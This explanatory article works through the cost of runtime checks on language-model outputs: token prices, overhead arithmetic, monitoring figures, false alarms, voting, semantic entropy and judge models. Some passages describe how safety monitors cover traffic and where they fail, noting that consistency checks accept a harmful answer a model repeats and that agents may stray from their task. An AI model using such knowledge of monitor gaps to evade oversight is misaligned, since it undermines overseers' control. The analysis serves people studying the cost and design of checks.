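# The inference cost of checking AI outputs at runtime, and who pays it

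## What a runtime check is and how its cost is counted

To train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, a company adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) using huge amounts of text until the model answers well. Inference is the later stage, when a user sends a request and the finished model computes a reply. A runtime check is any test of a model's input, reasoning, output or actions that runs while the system is in use, rather than before release. One such check puts the same question to the model several times and compares the answers. Another uses a second model to grade the reply. Others monitor traffic for problems such as a user seeking help with a weapon, or an agent (a model that acts by itself, running code or sending email) straying from its task. All of these checks use computing power at every request.

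### Tokens and prices

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In *Pricing*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates that an average 10-kilobyte web page contains about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. Providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, mostly charge by the token. According to *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025), they do this because the computing resources a request needs are directly proportional to the number of tokens in it.

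Input tokens (the prompt) cost less than output tokens (the reply) because the hardware processes them differently. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) describes inference as two phases. In the "prefill" phase, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, making full use of the chip's arithmetic units, and stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. In the "decode" phase, it generates the reply one token at a time, and the chip spends most of its time loading weights and cached results from memory rather than doing arithmetic.

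Providers' prices reflect this difference. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 and $12. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that the two rates differ by a factor of 3 to 8 across commercial providers.

The gap in energy can be much wider. Ruf and Detyniecki measured two small models on one type of NVIDIA chip and found that, with efficient serving software and a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, an output token took roughly 850 times as much energy as an input token. They ran one request at a time, but a provider that runs many together loads the weights once for all of them. That should shrink the ratio, though they leave the size of that effect to future work. A check that mostly processes input should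 still cost much less than one that mostly generates output.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that training is a large but mostly one-time expense, while inference uses energy for as long as the model operates. Similarly, a company pays for pre-release tests once per version, but the cost of a runtime check rises with traffic. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference compute for its products between August and December 2025. A check that added 1% to a $4 billion bill would have cost $40 million over those months, and a check that added 50% would have cost $2 billion.

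### Checks for errors and checks for harm

Some runtime checks look for mistakes, such as a wrong sum, an invented legal citation or code that fails. Others look for misuse, where the user wants something harmful, or misbehaviour, where the model does something nobody authorised. The distinction between mistakes and misbehaviour is not always clear. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies together as things monitoring can detect, and says that a detection can trigger automated safeguards or human review.

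Correcting an answer benefits the customer, who may be willing to pay for it, whereas blocking a weapons request mainly protects strangers. Both kinds of check run on the same chips, so an hour of chip time used for a second opinion on a tax return cannot be used to screen traffic for misuse or serve another customer.

### Overhead and a worked example

The overhead of a check is its computing cost divided by that of the work it checks. If a reply costs one cent to produce and half a cent to check, the overhead is 50%. Coverage is the share of traffic that a company checks. If the checked requests cost about as much to answer as the others, the average overhead across all traffic is coverage times the overhead on a checked request. For example, a check with 50% overhead that runs on one request in ten adds 5% to the total cost.

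Suppose a user sends a 1,000-token prompt and gets a 500-token reply from a model that costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If we use these prices as a proxy for computing cost, the prompt costs $0.0030 and the reply $0.0075, so the request costs $0.0105, or about one cent.

| Check added to the request | What it processes | Extra cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
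| Four further replies | 4 × (1,000 in, 500 out) | $0.0420 | 400% |
| Four further replies, prompt processed once | 4 × 500 out | $0.0300 | 286% |
| Judge model at the same prices | 1,500 in, 100 out | $0.0060 | about 57% |
| Small guard model at $0.075 and $0.30 | 1,500 in, 100 out | $0.00014 | about 1.4% |
| Probe | no extra tokens | almost nothing | almost 0% |

The first two rows differ because a model can read the prompt once and generate all five replies from it. Anthropic sells a similar feature called prompt caching. Storing a prompt for five minutes costs a quarter more than reading it normally, and reusing it in a later request costs a tenth of the normal input price on most models. With both charges included, the four extra replies come to about 304%.

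A judge model is a language model that reads another model's output and scores it or decides whether to accept it. In the example, it reads both the prompt and the reply and writes a short verdict. A guard model is a smaller model trained only to classify text as allowed or not allowed. The guard prices in the table come from OpenRouter's marketplace listing *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, which covers a safety model whose weights OpenAI has released for anyone to run. A probe is a small classifier that uses the internal activity that a model already produces while generating text, which is why Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the information as coming "almost for free".

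These percentages are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. The judge's 57% assumes that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. At a ratio of 3 it would be 72%, and at a ratio of 8 it would be 46%. If overhead were measured in energy and the 850-fold gap held, it would be about 20%, because the judge writes a fifth as much as the model it judges and reading would add almost nothing. If the judge also had to read a 2,000-token grading guide at full price, its cost would double, raising the overhead to 114%.

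For small checks, the percentage added to a request's cost depends most on the price of the model being guarded. Anthropic's current models range from Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40, to Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of ordinary length. The same guard model doing the same work would add about 0.5% to the cost of the example request on Fable and about 41% on Haiku.

### What a published percentage is a percentage of

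Companies have published a few overhead figures, but these are less comparable than they look. Anthropic reports that its first "constitutional classifiers", which screened Claude's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, raised compute costs by 23.7%. That percentage is measured against the compute cost of the guarded model, so it is an overhead in the sense used above.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used by a new monitoring system at roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". That percentage is relative to only the part of the company's inference compute that the monitors cover, in this case internal work such as training runs and evaluations in which the model uses tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say how large that part is.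 If it were a quarter of all inference compute (a made-up figure), the monitors would add about 5% to the total.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) uses yet another base. It reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of "total compute" in some recent launches, but it doesn't define the total. If the total includes the safety reasoning, the overhead was 19% of the remaining compute (16/84). If it also includes computing unrelated to answering users, the overhead on the answers was higher. Because the bases differ, ranking 23.7%, 20% and 16% by size would show very little about which company or system uses more compute for checking.

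### Errors and the costs outside the token bill

A check's accuracy is measured separately from its cost. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a check, because one that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each of its own conversations for misuse right after replying. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because the detection rates were measured against the stronger classifier's labels, they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

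Harmful requests are rare, so even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is harmful. In a million conversations, at the rates above, the check flags 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flags are right. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the review would take nearly 900 hours and cost about $18,000 at $20 an hour. In the worked example, answering a million requests costs $10,500, and screening them with the guard model costs about $140. The assumptions are invented, but they would have to be very wrong for a cheap guard to cost more to run than people cost to review its flags.

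Human review can also stop work. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI announced in August 2026, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A false alarm that takes longer to rule out therefore takes up staff time and interrupts the run.

Runtime checks also affect users by blocking some harmless queries. Anthropic's first classifiers led Claude to refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries, or 3,800 per million. Compute figures don't include these refusals, although a user who is refused without reason may well go elsewhere.

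A check also adds delay if it has to finish before the user sees the reply. OpenRouter lists delays of 0.17 and 0.36 seconds at the two companies that host the guard model in the example. Few people would notice that in a chat, but the delays would add up for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. OpenAI describes its reasoning-based safety checks as so slow and compute-intensive that it sometimes runs them asynchronously, so the user gets the reply while the check is still running. The company can still intervene, but by then the user may have read the text.

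### The safety tax

Researchers call the extra cost of a safe system, compared with an equally capable system without the safety work, a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) The computer scientist Paul Christiano brought the term into use in a 2019 talk, where he described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk as the earliest known source and says Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines the tax in economic terms as the marginal cost of choosing an aligned system when an equivalent unaligned one could be deployed instead, and builds a formal model of competing developers around it.

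LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where much of this discussion takes place, uses "tax" to mean more than money. It can include developers' time, extra compute or decreased performance. The entry also describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. The maximum tax would make the aligned system useless.

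Much of the technical literature uses "safety tax" only for lost ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it (train it further) on safety data. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured this loss in models trained to reason step by step. Fine-tuning two of them on examples of refusals made them less harmful but lowered their reasoning accuracy by 15.16 and 14.64 points. *SAVeR²* (2026) calculates the tax as J₀ − J, where J₀ is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J is its performance afterwards, and sets the tax to zero if performance did not fall.

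A runtime check leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its tax is mostly compute, unlike the tax in the formula. Wrongful refusals are the exception, since users experience them as lost ability. If a company has trained an ability out of a model, it has to retrain the model to restore that ability, and rivals can see the loss in test scores. But a company that checks all of its traffic can switch to checking a tenth of it at any time. This immediately cuts the check's computing bill by about 90%, and the replies look the same as before to nearly all users.

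Christiano distinguished between being willing to pay an alignment tax and making it smaller. In the worked example, a runtime check costs between almost nothing and four times as much as the reply, depending on the method. How large is the tax for checks that catch what they are supposed to catch, and does anyone avoid paying it?

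## Answering several times and comparing the answers

The most expensive check in the worked example was having the model answer the same question four more times. This works because a model's replies are partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually draws one by chance, so two runs on the same prompt can follow different reasoning and reach different answers. A company can take the most common answer, let a scorer pick the best one, or treat disagreement as a warning sign.

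### Majority voting

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced voting over sampled answers in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The model writes N solutions, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the answer with the most votes wins:

V(a) = number of solutions whose final answer is a

â = the answer a with the largest V(a)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which sampling 40 answers per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

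Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p on each try. If the tries are independent and N is odd, the vote is right with probability

P(N) = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of N. At p = 0.7 and three samples, the chance that all three are right is 34.3% and the chance that exactly two are right is 44.1%, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. Five samples give 84% and nine give 90%. The first four extra samples therefore buy 14 points, and the next four, which cost just as much, buy 6.

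Voting amplifies the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. If there are only two possible answers and the model is right 30% of the time, voting over nine samples reduces accuracy to 10%. With more possible answers, the right one can still win at that rate if the wrong answers are scattered. But *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if any single wrong answer is more likely than the right one, accuracy falls towards zero as the number of votes increases. In its tests on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, accuracy dropped beyond 15 votes because the wrong answer "2" came to dominate the vote on one problem.

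### Why the curve flattens

A company cares about accuracy across many questions, some harder than others, so *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) defines the curve as an average over questions. The table compares two invented models that both score 70% with a single answer. One has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, while the other has a 95% chance on half the questions and a 45% chance on the rest.

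| Answers sampled | Overhead | 70% on every question | 95% on half, 45% on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 200% | 78% | 71% |
| 5 | 400% | 84% | 70% |
| 9 | 800% | 90% | 69% |

With unlimited votes, the first model would reach 100% and the second would fall to 50%, because it would get every question in the harder half wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) states as a theorem that the error rate of a very large vote equals the share of cases in which a single vote is more likely wrong than right.

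A common summary of the effect is the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of two samples. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight votes at ρ = 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. The second model in the table has almost exactly that correlation. However many votes a company buys, N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 in this case. The formula describes only how much random variation the vote removes, so it doesn't show whether the vote is settling on a wrong answer.

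Measured correlations can be much higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two draws from the same model on rough numerical estimates. Thirty draws were equivalent to 1.10 independent draws, but cost thirty times as much as one.

Nitarach reports the opposite for olympiad mathematics, with negative correlations on every problem he could measure. These estimates are uninformative because his formula calculates both the accuracy and the rate of agreement from the same few votes on one problem. It therefore simplifies to −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of votes, regardless of how the votes are split. This gives −0.143 for eight votes and −0.5 for three, the same values he lists.

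His competition scores are more useful. He had five hours on one chip to solve 50 problems, and within that limit a better model helped more than extra votes. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, with eight votes per problem, averaged 39.3 over 21 runs. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with eight votes and scored only 26 with 32 votes, because each attempt then had less time. Giving the voters different instructions to try to make their errors less alike didn't reliably help either.

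### Best-of-n and the quality of the scorer

The right answer is often among the samples but loses the vote. The competition's hosts estimated that 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b would include a correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, while Nitarach's best voting run solved 42. Best-of-n is meant to recover such answers. The model generates n candidates y₁ to yₙ for a prompt x, a scorer r rates each one, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score r(x, yᵢ). The scorer may be a set of software tests, a small model that outputs a number, or a judge model that writes out its reasoning.

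In theory, best-of-n with a good verifier needs many fewer samples than voting. According to results summarised in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), the number needed depends on the gap in probability between the right answer and its closest rival. It grows with the square of 1/gap for voting, but only in proportion to 1/gap for best-of-n. If the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, voting needs about four times as many samples and best-of-n about twice as many.

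But the scorer also uses compute, and it makes mistakes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the mistakes. They looked at systems that keep generating code until a solution passes its tests. If a model is right with probability p, correct code always passes, and wrong code passes with probability f, then the solution that the system finally accepts is right with probability

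p / (p + (1 − p)f).

For a model that is right 30% of the time, with tests that pass a tenth of its wrong solutions, this limit is 81%. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so more compute can't raise the limit. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first try would beat the weaker one, however many attempts the weaker one made.

They generated at least 200 solutions per task on one coding benchmark and 50 on another, kept those that passed the ordinary tests, and ran them through a much larger hidden set. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Several could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o even with infinite attempts. When wrong solutions carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero. The models are now old, but the ceiling depends only on p and f. It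 disappears when the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks formal mathematical proofs.

### Voting against verification at equal compute

Earlier comparisons had often favoured best-of-n because they counted the solutions and left out the cost of scoring them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included both. In their experiments the same model solves a problem S times and then writes V reasoned checks of each solution, each ending in a yes or no. The system averages the verdicts and returns the solution with the highest score. If one check takes λ times as many tokens as one solution, the compute is proportional to

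C(S, V) = S(1 + λV).

Generating eight solutions and checking each four times, with λ = 2, takes 72 units of compute. Voting over eight solutions takes 8 units, so the same compute would be enough to vote over 72 solutions.

The experiments compared both methods over a wide range of compute budgets, with up to 256 solutions and 32 checks of each solution in the main experiment. Voting scored higher at low budgets. The table shows how much more compute the written checks needed to match voting, and then to beat its best score.

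| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting's best | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

MATH consists of school competition problems, and AIME is a harder American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Verification helped most on hard problems, where voting levels off at a low score. QwQ-32B, the only model in the table that reasons at length before answering, has the smallest multiples. A verifier trained for the job needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy. Verification may therefore take less compute as models get better at it, but these tests all use models from 2025 or earlier.

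*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) used a model that outputs a score without writing any reasoning, and combined its scores with the vote. This added almost nothing to the cost and, at practical budgets, beat verification that writes out its reasoning. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters picked the best of their own eight samples and scored 2.4 to 14.1 points below voting with the same number of tokens, although the two smallest gaps were within the margin of error.

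### Semantic entropy

Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. Sentences are harder to match because two can have the same meaning but share hardly any words. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and measures how scattered they are. Choosing an answer requires another method.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the calculation in three steps. The model first generates several answers to the same question. Next, an algorithm goes through them and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. Finally, it computes

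H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k. If ten answers all have the same meaning, H is 0. If eight agree and the other two share a different meaning, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A company can choose a threshold above which it withholds the answer or marks it as doubtful.

Comparing answers is meant to catch errors in which the model lacks the information and invents something different each time. This takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate the extra answers, and the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers, for example, form 45 pairs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) used a Bayesian estimate to reach the same detection performance with 41% fewer samples on average. Researchers have also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids the sampling.

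### Stopping early

Most questions don't need the full number of samples. Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, draws one answer at a time and stops once the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains the stopping rule. Suppose the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. If we assume that every split between them was equally likely beforehand, the leader's true share of the votes between them follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half passes a threshold.

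With a threshold of 95%, three identical answers aren't quite enough (93.8%), but four are (96.9%). If one answer differs, the most common answer needs six votes. This saves many samples compared with a fixed 40, but even the easiest question needs four answers, an overhead of 300%. *BARS* (2026) describes several other rules, including a simpler one that stops when the last few answers are the same. If that rule checks only the last two answers, the minimum overhead falls to 100%.

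A system that tests for a winning answer after every sample has many chances to stop when an answer is ahead only by luck. Newer methods use tests that remain valid however often the system checks the results. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses such a test to certify that the model would give the returned answer more than half the time. A scorer can speed this up, and a bad scorer can slow it down but can't invalidate the certificate. The certificate covers only what the model tends to answer, so a wrong answer that the model gives consistently would also be certified.

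DeepConf also abandons solutions halfway through. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define the model's confidence at each token as the average negative log-probability of the k most likely tokens:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σ log Pᵢ(j)

The confidence number is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the others in the top k then have very small probabilities. DeepConf averages this number over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each solution by its lowest window average. The model first writes 16 complete solutions. In the aggressive version, DeepConf sets the cutoff at the score that only the top tenth of these reach, and it stops any later solution as soon as a window's average drops below the cutoff. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the confidence-weighted vote or when the number of solutions reaches a limit.

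With a limit of 512 solutions, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.1% on AIME 2025 using 323 million tokens under plain voting, and 97.9% using 49 million with DeepConf. Across three models and four maths contests, DeepConf's aggressive version saved between 44% and 85% of the tokens, and accuracy fell in three of the twelve cases, by less than a percentage point each. Plain voting uses so many tokens that, even with these savings, DeepConf used about 78 times as many on AIME 2025 as a single answer, which scored 91.8% on average.

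Discarding weak solutions seems to matter more than weighting their votes. In Fu and colleagues' figures, weighting all 512 votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared weighted votes with plain ones in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and found no significant improvement in any of them. He did not test discarding. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) suggests that much of the sampling is unnecessary. Over 15 combinations of model and test, a fixed 256 samples gave 79.71% accuracy, while choosing the number of samples by the model's certainty gave 79.54% at 17.6% of the cost.

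### What reasoning models changed

Most current models can reason at length before they answer. Within a single reply they may try an approach, find a mistake and start again, which gives some of the intended benefit of repeated sampling. On questions that such a model nearly always gets right, voting can correct few errors. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that taking 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points on questions that require combining facts from several documents, while using about 20 times as many tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on maths problems rose from 98% to 99.2% with three samples and to 99.6% with fifteen.

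The second result is better than it looks, since taking three samples removed more than half of the errors. But it comes from only a few questions, and Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, as the standard method does.

Voting can still improve accuracy on hard problems, even when the model reasons before each answer. On HMMT 2025, a difficult university-run contest, Fu and colleagues measured gpt-oss-120b's accuracy at 78.9% with one answer and 92.9% with a vote over 512 answers.

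Althoubi's main experiment isolates the effect of reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so he ran two of them both ways on five tests, with eight answers per problem. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match, which makes errors harder to outvote. For the 32-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the model usually got wrong from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled on the MATH problems, and voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement whether reasoning was on or off.

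Researchers disagree about whether a second attempt should start fresh or build on the first. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that independent answers beat successive revisions in maths and coding for the same number of solutions. A model that could see its earlier answer reasoned less and often repeated it. The revisions therefore probably used fewer tokens, in which case the two methods weren't compared at equal cost.

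*The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared revision with independent answers at equal compute, and revision won in 43 of 45 configurations. In its most striking case, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 with revision and only 30.0% with six independent answers. The 30.0% is oddly low, since Fu and colleagues measured 71.7% for one answer from the much smaller Qwen3-32B. The independent answers may have been too short for the model to reason properly.

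Reasoning has a clearer advantage over voting for long chains of simple steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) sampled several answers per turn from a Gemma 3 model without reasoning and combined them by vote, using as many tokens as reasoning would have used. Voting recovered only a small part of the benefit of reasoning.

Reasoning has therefore replaced repeated sampling for routine questions, but repeated sampling is still used for hard tasks where accuracy is worth a high price. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Sol Ultra, which runs several agents on a task, scored 91.9% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, against 88.8% for a single agent. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that coding agents on long runs soon improve no faster than they would by repeatedly starting over independently and keeping the best result.

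### Where comparison fails

Open-ended questions may have no single answer to agree on, since two good essays can make different points without either being wrong. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) grouped answers by meaning and returned one from the largest group. On maths problems, this raised accuracy from 59% to 67.5% with 32 samples. On questions that call for a long answer, it made no measurable difference at any number of samples up to 64.

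An agent can't send five emails or make five payments and then keep the best one. It can, however, propose several actions and carry out only one. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) saves compute by examining the choice more closely only when the proposals disagree. An agent can also rehearse whole sequences of actions in a simulator. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), the simulator is a model that predicts how the outside system would respond. Choosing among 16 rehearsals raised GPT-5.4's success rate on one benchmark from 52% to 79%, but the company pays for all 16 rehearsals and for the simulator.

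Comparing answers fails most seriously when the model makes the same error every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers from several models, drew 15 more samples for each, and tested semantic entropy separately on errors that varied between samples and errors that stayed the same. They measured the probability that the method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the constant ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones, so this check misses a larger share of errors as models grow.

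A company that accepts an answer whenever the samples agree can accept many wrong ones. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, pooled 265,000 samples that 53 people had drawn for a university course. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The prompts varied and GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so the 48% figure is weak evidence about current systems. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers was 28%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that two signals that take little compute, agreement among a few samples and token-level uncertainty, did not reliably predict on which questions voting would make the answers worse.

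Asking different models helps only if their errors differ. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The overlap can be much larger on multiple-choice questions, where one wrong option may be more tempting than the others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that polling twelve models on medical questions cost 10.2 times as much as using the best one alone and scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3% for the best one.

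None of these methods can detect misuse. A model tricked into giving weapons instructions may give them in every sample, and the methods would treat that agreement as a reason to accept the answer.

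## Judge models and their distilled versions

A judge model examines the content of a single answer, so it can catch mistakes and harmful replies that a model repeats every time.

### What a judge reads and what it returns

A judge receives the request, the answer, and usually a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for a good or acceptable answer. It may also receive source documents, a reference answer, or a second answer for comparison. Its output can be a yes or no, a score from 1 to 5, a preference between two answers, or several paragraphs of reasoning that end in a verdict. Preferences suit best-of-n selection, where the system has several candidate answers. A live reply is usually the only candidate, so the company needs a score or a yes or no.

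The cost of checking one answer is roughly

cost = J × K × (Tᵢₙ · pᵢₙ + Tₒᵤₜ · pₒᵤₜ),

where J is the number of judges, K is the number of passes each one makes, Tᵢₙ and Tₒᵤₜ are the tokens it reads and writes, and pᵢₙ and pₒᵤₜ are their prices. The size of the judge enters through the prices. In the worked example, a judge at the same prices as the guarded model wrote a 100-token verdict and added 57% to the cost of the request. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning instead, the overhead would be 186%, and three such judges would bring it to 557%.

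Many judges favour an answer for its position when comparing two, so careful users commonly run both orders, which doubles the cost. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models from around 2024 and found that swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Newer judges are steadier. The strongest ones in Subramanian's *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) changed 8% to 13% of their verdicts after a swap on one benchmark.

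### What a better judge costs

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy, fees and delay for judges from several companies. The cheapest was TypeSafe's Jev, a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. TypeSafe charged $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. The other judges also returned only a verdict and probabilities, though most of the newer ones reasoned briefly first.

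In the table, RewardBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two replies across chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench does the same for pairs in which the better reply is the correct one, in knowledge, logic, maths and code. HaluEval tests whether a judge can tell if the supplied evidence supports an answer.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Median delay |
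|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 92.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | $0.044 | 0.15 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% | 86.1% | $0.39 | 0.55 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 76.0% | 83.7% | $0.51 | 0.87 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | $5.04 | 3.14 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 87.6% | $5.89 | 2.28 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% | $6.09 | 1.74 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% | $12.18 | 1.89 s |

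A GPT-6 Astra judgment cost 1.2 cents, slightly more than the whole request in the worked example. A Jev judgment would have added about 0.4% to the cost of that request. GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as Astra, the most expensive judge, on all three tests at half the price.

A judge costing 277 times as much was at most one point more accurate on RewardBench and HaluEval, but 14.5 points more accurate on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues attribute this to whether a judge can read the verdict off the text or has to work it out. Across their pooled benchmarks, Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality, refusals and answers with evidence attached. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. Both judges scored 99% to 100% on pairs of programs where the bug was visible in the code, but Jev fell 21 points behind on programming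 problems where the judge had to trace what the program would do.

The benchmark labels contain errors, so a member of the team reviewed disputed cases without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. On JudgeBench, the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 Astra in 57 of 69 disagreements and with Jev in one, so label errors don't explain that gap. On RewardBench, the two judges had tied, but GPT-6 Astra led by 3 points after the review.

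Elaborate writing also misled Jev more than it misled GPT-6 Astra. When the worse answer was the more elaborately written one, Jev's accuracy on another benchmark fell from 85.4% to 76.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 91.8% to 90.1%. Paying for a more expensive model didn't help with long answers that had no evidence attached. Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 all agreed with human labels on hallucination 54% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet their average reported confidence was above 90%.

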